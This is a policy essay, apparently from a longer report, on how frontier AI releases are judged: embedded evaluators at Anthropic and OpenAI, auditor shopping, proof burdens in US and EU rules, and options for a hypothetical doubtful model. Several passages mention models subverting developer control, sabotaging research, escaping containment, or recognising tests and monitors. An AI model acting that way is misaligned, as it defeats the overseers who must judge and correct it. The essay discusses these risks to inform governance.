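Developers still make the final decision on most releases. The developer pays for the assessment, sees everything and chooses what to publish, and it can cancel the release. It also loses money if it does. In 2026 the largest companies began to let outsiders examine their work, on these terms:

| Judge | Who pays | What it can see | What it may publish | Can it stop a release? |
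|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | The developer | Everything | Whatever it chooses | Yes |
| METR at Anthropic | METR's donors; Anthropic supplies computing | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk staff see | Its findings, after redactions | No |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Unclear | Selected models, training data and monitoring records | Two reports, after redactions | No |
| METR at OpenAI | METR's donors | Records and versions of the model from OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Its findings, after redactions | No |
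| Transluce at OpenAI | Transluce; OpenAI supplies computing | A handful of models, selected tests and past transcripts | Results on released models only, after redactions | No |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Unclear | The internal workings of models | Some findings, though its main audience is OpenAI's researchers | No |
| Auditors under the White House accord | The company that hires them | Left open | Left open | No |

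METR has the widest access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes "employee-like access" for a METR team, including company laptops, office space and internal tools. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports, but it can require redactions in categories set in advance, such as customer data and details of model design. METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction was justified.

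Redactions can still remove most of the key evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic had the right to redact anything non-public, and it removed a majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative, explaining that the information could help other developers. METR published its main conclusions and a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss. But it also reported that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's choice among them. In METR's earlier *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to the conclusions, apart from exceptions noted in the text.

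METR took no payment for the Anthropic assessment, although Anthropic let METR use its models for free, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The assessment took the equivalent of two and a half people working full-time for eleven weeks and included about fifteen interviews. Donors fund METR, which refuses donations from employees of frontier AI companies.

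Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks the rules for financial auditors would probably disqualify METR.

METR has published criticism of Anthropic's survey and early warning threshold, which suggests that METR doesn't simply approve whatever it sees. But in both reviews it accepted Anthropic's conclusion that the risk was low or very low. That agreement doesn't show whether METR is independent or deferential, because either kind of reviewer would accept a correct conclusion. The harder test will come when METR thinks a model is too dangerous to release, since the arrangement doesn't oblige Anthropic to act on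 METR's judgment.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September 2026 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also promised outside evaluators "employee-like access". The programme OpenAI announced in November is narrower. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, says that only two of the four groups seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal messages. Von Arx thinks interviews matter because employees tell outsiders what they are missing. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

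Apollo Research's assignment is the closest to judging a safety case. Its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months testing whether OpenAI's models work against their developer's control. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) reports that the team will assess four claims: that training did not reward such subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it can say if OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

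Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the pilot's terms in unusual detail. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff will review the tests that OpenAI uses to detect deception and similar behaviour. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, though Transluce will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which is a serious gap given the risk of sabotage inside the company.

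The full version of Transluce's report will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. OpenAI announced in 2024 that this committee could delay a release. But the report may come too late, since a six-week review cannot delay the release of a model that goes on sale in the review's third week.

Goodfire looks less like a judge, because it will examine models' internal workings mainly to help OpenAI's own researchers improve them. Mowshowitz compares this to contract work. It may make the models safer, but a regulator should count it as part of the developer's evidence and still find someone independent to review it.

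### Auditors by 31 December

The White House has asked for less than either company had promised. In September 2026, six companies signed an accord calling for independent audits and a board committee to review progress. President Trump called it "morally binding". Duball reports in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the signatories announced no means of enforcing it.

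SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By the same date, each company is to form an internal safety team and announce a plan for technical controls. Minimum internal standards for those controls are due by 31 January 2027, and the companies aim to have their board committees meet by then. The pledges are voluntary and set no date for the auditors to finish.

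The auditors may start work a month before there are any standards to check, and each company will write its own standards. An auditor could truthfully report that a company met all of them even if those standards were far too weak to show that a model was safe. An auditor can ask for records and notice when they are missing, but that is closer to a burden of production than a burden of persuasion.

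### When the company chooses its judge

A strict threshold gives little protection if the developer can look for a lenient auditor. Suppose a model has a 2% chance of being dangerous and the threshold is 1%, so it should fail. Each auditor has a 20% chance of wrongly approving it. If a regulator assigns one auditor, the model gets through 20% of the time. If the developer can consult several auditors and publish only a favourable report, the model gets through about 67% of the time with five auditors and about 89% with ten, assuming the auditors make their mistakes independently.

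This can happen even when the auditors are honest. Auditors who want more work and know that companies prefer lenient reviewers have a reason to give the developer the benefit of the doubt.

Economists have tested this in Gujarat, India, where factories used to choose and pay the auditors who measured their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment in which the researchers assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution even though the limit had not changed. Because the researchers changed several things at once, the experiment does not show how much of the improvement came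 from taking away the factories' choice of auditor.

AI companies still have that choice. *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (Ruberry, 2026) reports that in September 2026 Anthropic declined to submit its latest model to a leading British AI safety institute. Anthropic and OpenAI select their own evaluators, and *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (Reuters, 2026) cites two people who said that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The companies reasonably fear that trade secrets will reach their rivals, but outsiders often need the same information to judge the risk.

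Delaying publication can also weaken a review. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI wants assessors to give it time to fix problems before they publish. This is sensible for a security flaw that criminals could exploit. But if assessors find that a model should not go on sale, the delay is safe only if the company holds back the model while it works on the problem.

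The way evaluators are paid is easier to change. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic is paying the consulting firm Accenture to evaluate it, although the company acknowledges that pooled or government funding would be better. A pooled fund would copy one part of the Gujarat experiment. The other parts, random assignment and rechecking, would require companies to give up choosing their own evaluators.

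## Writing the rule for cases that stay in doubt

Reviewers will often finish with evidence that neither clears a model nor shows that it is dangerous. Model M is an example. The threshold for approving it is a 0.1% chance that it is dangerous. After it passes the test, that chance is still 4.6% if dangerous models usually pass, or 0.5% if they rarely do. A release rule has to determine what happens to M next.

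Lawmakers, officials and companies have produced several such rules since 2024. They differ on who has the burden of proof, what they must prove, how certain the proof must be, and what happens to the model in the meantime.

### Early rules in California and Europe

California's SB 1047, State Senator Scott Wiener's 2024 bill, would have covered AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. Early versions required a developer to provide "reasonable assurance" that its model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties. Under the bill, this did not mean full or practical certainty. In August 2024, after AI companies objected, lawmakers replaced the phrase with "reasonable care", a familiar standard from negligence law.

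The change from reasonable assurance to reasonable care shifted the standard from the model to the developer's conduct. A company that ran every test a careful rival would run could show reasonable care even if the results left it unsure whether its model was safe. The burden of proof also moved to the state attorney general, who would have had to prove in any lawsuit that the developer was careless. The final version still prohibited releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so careful testing would not have excused a company that ignored a bad result. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September.

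SB 53, which California did pass in 2025, requires less. Large frontier developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, publish a report when they release a new model, and tell the state about serious incidents. This is a burden of production, so a company can admit that it does not know whether its model has dangerous intent and still release the model if its own framework allows that.

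New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* reports signs of a consensus that developers should adopt and publish safety frameworks. In *Trust but Verify*, Ziosi (2026) expects how California carries out SB 53 to affect AI governance elsewhere in the United States and abroad. SB 53 has no rule for holding back a model whose safety remains in doubt, so governments that copy it will lack one too.

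The European Union's AI Act does give developers a burden of persuasion, but only on whether a general-purpose model poses systemic risk, which roughly means a risk of large-scale harm across the EU. The law presumes that a model poses this risk if the developer used more than 10²⁵ calculations to train it. The developer can try to rebut the presumption with "sufficiently substantiated" arguments that its model is an exception. If the European Commission is not convinced, the developer can still sell the model but must test it for systemic risks, reduce them, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents.

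This approach works well when evidence is thin. Officials don't have to prove anything about a new model before the extra duties apply, and if the presumption is wrong, the developer loses some time and money but can still release the model. But the presumption only determines which duties M's developer has, not whether a 4.6% chance of danger is too high.

### Release controls without a published standard

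In June 2026 the US government began to control releases without publishing a standard. President Trump signed an executive order early that month to set up voluntary federal reviews of new frontier models, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three year preemption of state laws* (2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick then ordered Anthropic to get US approval before foreign nationals could use its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models.

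Bloomberg Government's *Lutnick’s Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026) calls the order an unprecedented use of export control law because it restricted using a model as well as transferring technology. The order also covered people inside the United States. Just Security found it unclear why the government had singled out Anthropic's models.

OpenAI also limited the launch of GPT-5.6 to a small group of trusted partners at the government's request. It agreed voluntarily, but it had just seen what the government could do to a company's models. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the restriction as "bad news". On 8 July, Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center for American Progress concludes that this formalised government approval of frontier releases.

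In effect, the developer carried the burden of persuasion, because its model stayed restricted until officials were satisfied. But nobody outside the process knew what the developer had to prove or how strong the proof had to be. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the new approach as more proactive but volatile. The Cato Institute wanted Congress to pass a framework instead. The R Street Institute quotes Thierer and Chilson, who compared the threat of intervention to a sword of Damocles over every AI lab.

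Several of these critics generally oppose strict regulation, but people who favour it have the same reason to object. A developer that does not know what evidence would be enough cannot plan tests to provide it, and may lobby officials instead. The best defence of an unwritten rule is that officials may discover a new danger before anyone has written a standard for it, and that explaining the danger in public could help attackers. These reasons could justify acting quickly and keeping some details secret, but not leaving the developer without an explanation.

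### The FRONTIER Act

Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act in Congress on 23 July 2026 with four colleagues from both parties. According to the commentary *Congress moves at tech pace*, the act came from the part of a 269-page draft that dealt with frontier models. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists the bill as pending in a House committee.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) comes close to putting the approval threshold into law. It counts safety measures as acceptable if they make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the probability and size of both. Suppose the act covers every kind of harm M could cause. M fails the comparison at a 4.6% chance of danger, because releasing it has an expected harm of about 46 units and an expected benefit of just under 1. It also fails at 0.5%, where the expected harm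 is still about 5 units.

But failing does not block a release. The largest developers, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, must hire a licensed verification organisation to make this assessment. If the organisation finds problems, it recommends corrections, and the developer describes what it has done or intends to do. The organisation then gives its opinion on whether that is enough. It must refer the model to the Secretary of Commerce only if it finds an imminent catastrophic risk, and it must do so within 72 hours.

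The act gives these organisations a reason to be careful. An organisation can lose its licence if a model it verified turns out to lack acceptable safety measures, unless it can show that it identified the problem, recommended an adequate correction and was ignored. It has less to fear from victims, because someone who sues it over an injury must prove wilful misconduct by clear and convincing evidence, the standard that American courts use for committing people to mental hospitals.

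The Secretary can suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that presents an imminent catastrophic risk. The process has four stages:

1. The Secretary issues a provisional order on a preliminary view of the evidence. The developer normally gets notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger is too urgent. The order takes effect at once and lasts up to 45 days.
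2. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the Secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. At the hearing the Secretary must share the information behind the order and has the burden of showing that "adequate evidence" supports it.
3. To continue the restriction, the Secretary must issue a final order with a written finding that gives the facts and reasons. It lasts 90 days, and the Secretary can renew it only by making a new finding on the facts at that time.
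4. The developer can challenge a final order in a federal court in Washington. The court can overturn it only if it is arbitrary, capricious or otherwise unlawful.

The government's burden is lighter than it looks, because the act does not define "adequate evidence" and the Secretary, or an officer the Secretary appoints, decides whether the Secretary has met the burden. In court, the developer has the harder task, because an order can be reasonable and lawful even if the judge would have decided differently.

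The time limits help the developer, however. A provisional order and a final order together last at most 135 days. If the Secretary cannot justify a new finding by then, the developer can release the model even if nobody has shown that it is safe.

What the Secretary must prove also depends on the word "imminent". The act defines an imminent catastrophic risk as a "present or impending" one. A catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material risk" that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident of certain kinds. On a literal reading, the *risk* has to be present, even if the harm might come years later. The Secretary would then not have to prove that M is probably dangerous, and it might be enough to prove a 4.6% chance that it is.

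These claims are very different. A prosecutor might prove beyond reasonable doubt that a revolver had one bullet in its six chambers, even though it would probably not fire if someone pulled the trigger once. If the claim to be proved is about risk, a rule can therefore set a high standard of proof and still stop a model that is probably safe. The FRONTIER Act does not specify how small a material risk can be, so one Secretary might stop M at a risk of 0.5% while another allowed it at 4.6%.

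The act would also end the practice that began in June. No official, including the President, could restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk except through this process. An administration could still try to avoid the process by giving another reason, such as keeping technology away from foreign rivals.

In December, Trahan put forward a revised version, and the main reported change concerns the states. The July bill would have barred them from imposing new disclosure, outside audit and incident reporting duties on AI developers for catastrophic risk, and the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* lists California's SB 53 among the laws it targeted. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) report in *The strongest AI bills yet* that the revised version leaves stronger state laws in place. It still sets no binding federal safety standards. A state could therefore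 try to add a stricter rule for doubtful models, such as requiring approval before release. Obernolte has not formally joined the new version.

### Anthropic's leaked draft

On 16 October, Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the draft set limits on harm similar to those in the FRONTIER Act. The government could block a model only over a foreseeable and imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. The harm would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model that escaped its developer's control.

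The Commerce Department would have to petition a federal court to block a model. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, reports that the court would decide every question "without deference" to the department or to independent evaluators. The judge would therefore have to reach a new conclusion from the evidence, rather than ask only whether the department's conclusion was reasonable.

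The court would also have to consider how blocking the model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin, of the advocacy group Encode, objects that the draft does not require the court to consider how the public might be harmed if the model is *not* blocked. This omission may matter less than Calvin suggests, because the department's whole case would be about that harm. But a judge could require the department to prove the danger first, and then weigh only the harm from blocking the model.

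Hashim's other main complaint is that under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, and the Commerce Department could never set standards for them or for what counts as a safe model. Charlie Bullock, of the legal research group LawAI, expects auditors to compete by offering the cheapest and least bothersome audits. The draft would also stop state courts and legislatures from suspending a model because of catastrophic risk, so Calvin thinks it would probably make a dangerous model harder to stop than under existing law. But Hashim prefers the draft to the FRONTIER Act on company security, models that escape containment and the automation of AI research.

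An Anthropic spokesperson told Politico that the draft contained "sensible policies", according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Anthony Cimino, who leads the company's federal affairs team, later admitted that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and promised to revise it. He said the draft put Anthropic's published proposals into legal language for a few congressional offices. It left out some things the company wanted, partly because some ideas were too new.

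Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replies that a company that circulates a bill is asking for what the bill contains. Cimino's explanation is reasonable for the missing provisions, but it is a weaker answer to the complaint about the court, because Anthropic chose to include that procedure.

The events of June are a better argument for it. A department that can block a model for reasons nobody can check might use that power against a company it dislikes, and an independent judge would be some protection. But the model could stay on sale while the judge considered the case, unless the court issued a temporary order to stop sales.

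Congress could avoid this by letting the department act quickly without requiring judges to defer to it. The department could suspend a model immediately for a few weeks, but would then have to persuade a judge who decided the question independently. American law already treats dangerous defendants in roughly this way. The police can hold someone after an arrest, but the government must soon prove to a judge that the person is dangerous.

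### Approval before release

Hashim and colleagues describe Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, as a full licensing system, in which a developer needs approval before it can release an advanced model. They think it would in effect formalise what the Trump administration already does. If officials did nothing, the developer could not release the model, whereas the FRONTIER Act would allow the release. Congress made the same change to drug law in 1962, when it stopped allowing new drugs onto the market simply because officials had not acted.

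A licence requirement is only as strict as the standard for granting a licence. If the regulator approved every model whose developer had filed a report, MONITOR would add little to SB 53. If the regulator applied M's threshold of 0.1%, it would refuse M. Independent verification organisations would do the testing, as under the FRONTIER Act, so the result would also depend on how strict those organisations were.

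The SAFE AI Act would give more of this work to the government. Its sponsors are Democrats Sara Jacobs and Don Beyer and Republican Celeste Maloy. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) quotes Maloy as saying that companies should be able to show "they've done their homework" before their most powerful systems go into wide use. That phrase could describe a burden of production, because a company can do all the work expected of it and still not know whether its systems are safe.

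The discussion draft that followed in December goes further. As Hashim and colleagues describe it, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. The models would have to meet government safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Developers would also be liable if their models' unintended actions harmed third parties.

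The SAFE draft would also let the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a testing body within the Commerce Department, regulate how companies develop models. The Center could require companies to limit how fast their models' capabilities grow and to keep a set level of human oversight. This could help where doubt arises because models improve faster than the methods for testing them.

Most of this would take effect only after 18 months, which Hashim and colleagues consider the draft's biggest problem. Until then the Secretary would have emergency orders, which could be used almost immediately. The rule for a model whose safety is in doubt would therefore start out much like the FRONTIER Act's and become stricter later.

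In September, Senate negotiators were working on another combination. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, their draft would override state AI laws, impose a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models. The duty of care would revive the kind of standard SB 1047 ended up with, but the government could also act before any harm occurred.

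The table compares the rules. The entries for MONITOR and SAFE follow the description by Hashim and colleagues.

| Rule | Who must prove | What they must prove | How surely | What happens meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version (vetoed) | The state, if it sues | The developer broke its duties, such as reasonable care | Balance of probabilities, the usual civil standard | The developer can release the model |
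| SB 53 | Nobody has to prove safety or danger | The developer has only to publish its framework and reports | No standard | The developer can release the model |
| EU AI Act presumption | The developer | The model is an exception and poses no systemic risk | "Sufficiently substantiated" arguments | The developer can sell the model but has extra duties |
| US controls from June 2026 | In effect, the developer | Unpublished | Unpublished | The model stays restricted |
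| FRONTIER Act, July version | The Secretary of Commerce | The model presents an imminent catastrophic risk | "Adequate evidence" at the hearing | The developer can release the model until the Secretary issues an order |
| Anthropic's draft | The Commerce Department | The model poses a foreseeable and imminent risk of great harm | Enough to persuade a court that owes the department no deference | The developer can release the model until the court blocks it |
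| MONITOR Act | In effect, the developer | The model qualifies for approval | Depends on the test for approval | The model stays back |
| SAFE AI Act draft | In effect, the developer | The model meets government safety standards | Depends on those standards | The model stays back, once the standards apply |

### Model M under each rule

Model M is hypothetical. The next table shows how the American rules would apply to it if its developer were large enough for every rule to cover and M could cause the kinds of harm the rules describe.

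| Rule | M at 4.6% | M at 0.5% |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, final version | The developer could release it, but probably unlawfully | The same, though the state would have a weaker case |
| SB 53 | Released | Released |
| US controls from June 2026 | Unpredictable | Unpredictable |
| FRONTIER Act, either version | Released unless the government steps in | Released, with less chance that the government steps in |
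| Anthropic's draft | Probably released | Almost certainly released |
| MONITOR Act | Held back unless the regulator approves it | Held back, with a better chance of approval |
| SAFE AI Act draft, in full effect | Held back unless it meets the standards | Held back unless it meets the standards |
| Approval threshold of 0.1% | Refused | Refused |

The SB 1047 result depends on how courts judge carelessness. Some American judges apply a test from a 1947 case, under which a person is careless if they skip a precaution that costs less than the expected harm it would prevent. Holding M back costs much less than the expected harm from releasing it, so under this test releasing it is careless whether the risk is 4.6% or 0.5%. But the state could sue only if it found out about the risk, and a lawsuit after a catastrophe could not prevent the harm to its victims.

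M does badly under the threshold and fairly well under most of the rules because its risk is small in ordinary terms. A judge told that M was 95% likely to be harmless might think the government had lost its case. A 4.6% chance of harm is too high because the error-cost ratio is 999, and none of these rules states such a ratio. The FRONTIER Act comes closest because it compares benefits and risks, but it does so to assess developers, not to decide on releases.

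The burden of proof also affects which of M's two figures a decision-maker uses. Nobody knows how many dangerous models would have passed the test, and that uncertainty favors the side without the burden. If the government must prove danger but can't show that dangerous models often pass, the decision-maker may use 0.5% or lower. If the developer must prove safety but can't show that dangerous models rarely pass, the decision-maker may use 4.6% or higher.

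### Choices for a doubtful model

A regulator that is unsure about M has options between a full release and a permanent ban. It can refuse release for now, allow a limited release, allow a wider release with conditions, or issue an order that expires.

**Refusal** is the right choice for M if the only alternative is a full public release, because both figures are far above 0.1%. It is least burdensome when the developer knows what evidence would change the decision, so a refusal should state the weakest part of the case and what result would fix it. A refusal that covers only public release leaves the developer free to use M internally, where a model with dangerous intent could sabotage research or escape. The FRONTIER and SAFE proposals both cover internal use partly for this reason.

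**Limited release.** The regulator could let only a small group of trusted users use M, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.6. This is better than refusal if it reduces the possible harm enough relative to the benefits. Suppose a limited release provides a tenth of the benefits of a full one. If M has a 0.5% chance of being dangerous, a limited release is worthwhile only if it also cuts the possible harm to about 1/50 of that from a full release. At a 4.6% chance, it would have to cut the harm to about 1/480.

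Those cuts are realistic for some dangers. If the main worry is that criminals will misuse a model, selecting users carefully may remove nearly all of the risk. Selection helps much less if the worry is that the model itself has dangerous intent, because a single trusted user might give it access to a power grid or a laboratory. The regulator would then need to restrict what M can do as well as who can use it.

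**Conditional release with monitoring.** The developer could release M widely, monitor it, and switch it off at the first serious warning. If monitoring preserved all of M's benefits, it would have to prevent about 80% of the expected harm to justify release at a 0.5% risk, and about 98% at a 4.6% risk. The developer could plant bad behaviour and measure how much of it the monitoring catches, but a model that can recognise tests may also recognise monitors, so the regulator should treat the measured rate as the best case. The developer also can't monitor or switch off copies of a model that anyone can download.

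A rule can also impose conditions because of doubt alone, without any finding of danger. In May 2025, Anthropic's policy required stricter safeguards for any model that could significantly help people with basic technical training to make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had ruled out this ability in earlier models. It had not established that Claude Opus 4 had the ability, but it could not rule it out either, so it released the model with the stricter safeguards, including filters against requests for help with such weapons and better protection against theft.

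Doubt counted against the developer, but it led to extra protection rather than a refusal. That is a good rule when the safeguards are known to work and are a small burden compared with the possible harm. It is less useful when the doubt is about hidden intent, because nobody has safeguards that reliably contain a capable model that is trying to evade them.

The company's policy at the time also committed Anthropic to pause if its safeguards were not good enough. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitments to pause, arguing that one company's pause would do little good if its rivals carried on. Rivals do lower the error-cost ratio, as Anthropic assumed. But the change removed its promise about what it would do in the hardest cases, when it can neither rule out a danger nor contain it. Anthropic can still hold a model back, but outsiders can no longer rely on the policy to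 make it do so.

A short suspension order is most useful when someone knows which test would settle the matter and can finish it before the order expires. If M is at 0.5%, one more pass on an equally good, independent test would bring it below its threshold, and the FRONTIER Act's 90 days might be enough to run that test. If M is at 4.6% and only weak tests are available, it would need 41 more passes, so the order would probably expire with M still in doubt.

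What happens when an order expires therefore matters as much as how long it lasts. Under the FRONTIER Act, the restriction lapses and the developer can release the model unless the Secretary makes a new finding. This protects developers from officials who never reach a decision. Lawmakers could instead put the time limit on the permission, to protect the public from a developer that stops looking for problems once its model is on sale. For example, a regulator might approve M for six months with limited access, after which the developer would have to withdraw it or justify another six months with new evidence.

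Lawmakers could use both defaults, depending on a model's capability. Permission for a model with modest capabilities would continue unless the government renewed its case against the model, while permission for one that could cause a catastrophe would end unless the developer renewed its case for safety.

One legal power can support several of these choices. An order under the FRONTIER Act can apply to particular users, purposes or means of access, and can depend on whether the developer has put certain safeguards in place. It must also state what would lead the Secretary to lift it. The Secretary could ban M's use on critical infrastructure, allow supervised research, and promise to lift the order if M passed an agreed examination of its internal workings. The developer would then know what it had to prove, which Anthropic's customers and rivals could not work out in June 2026.
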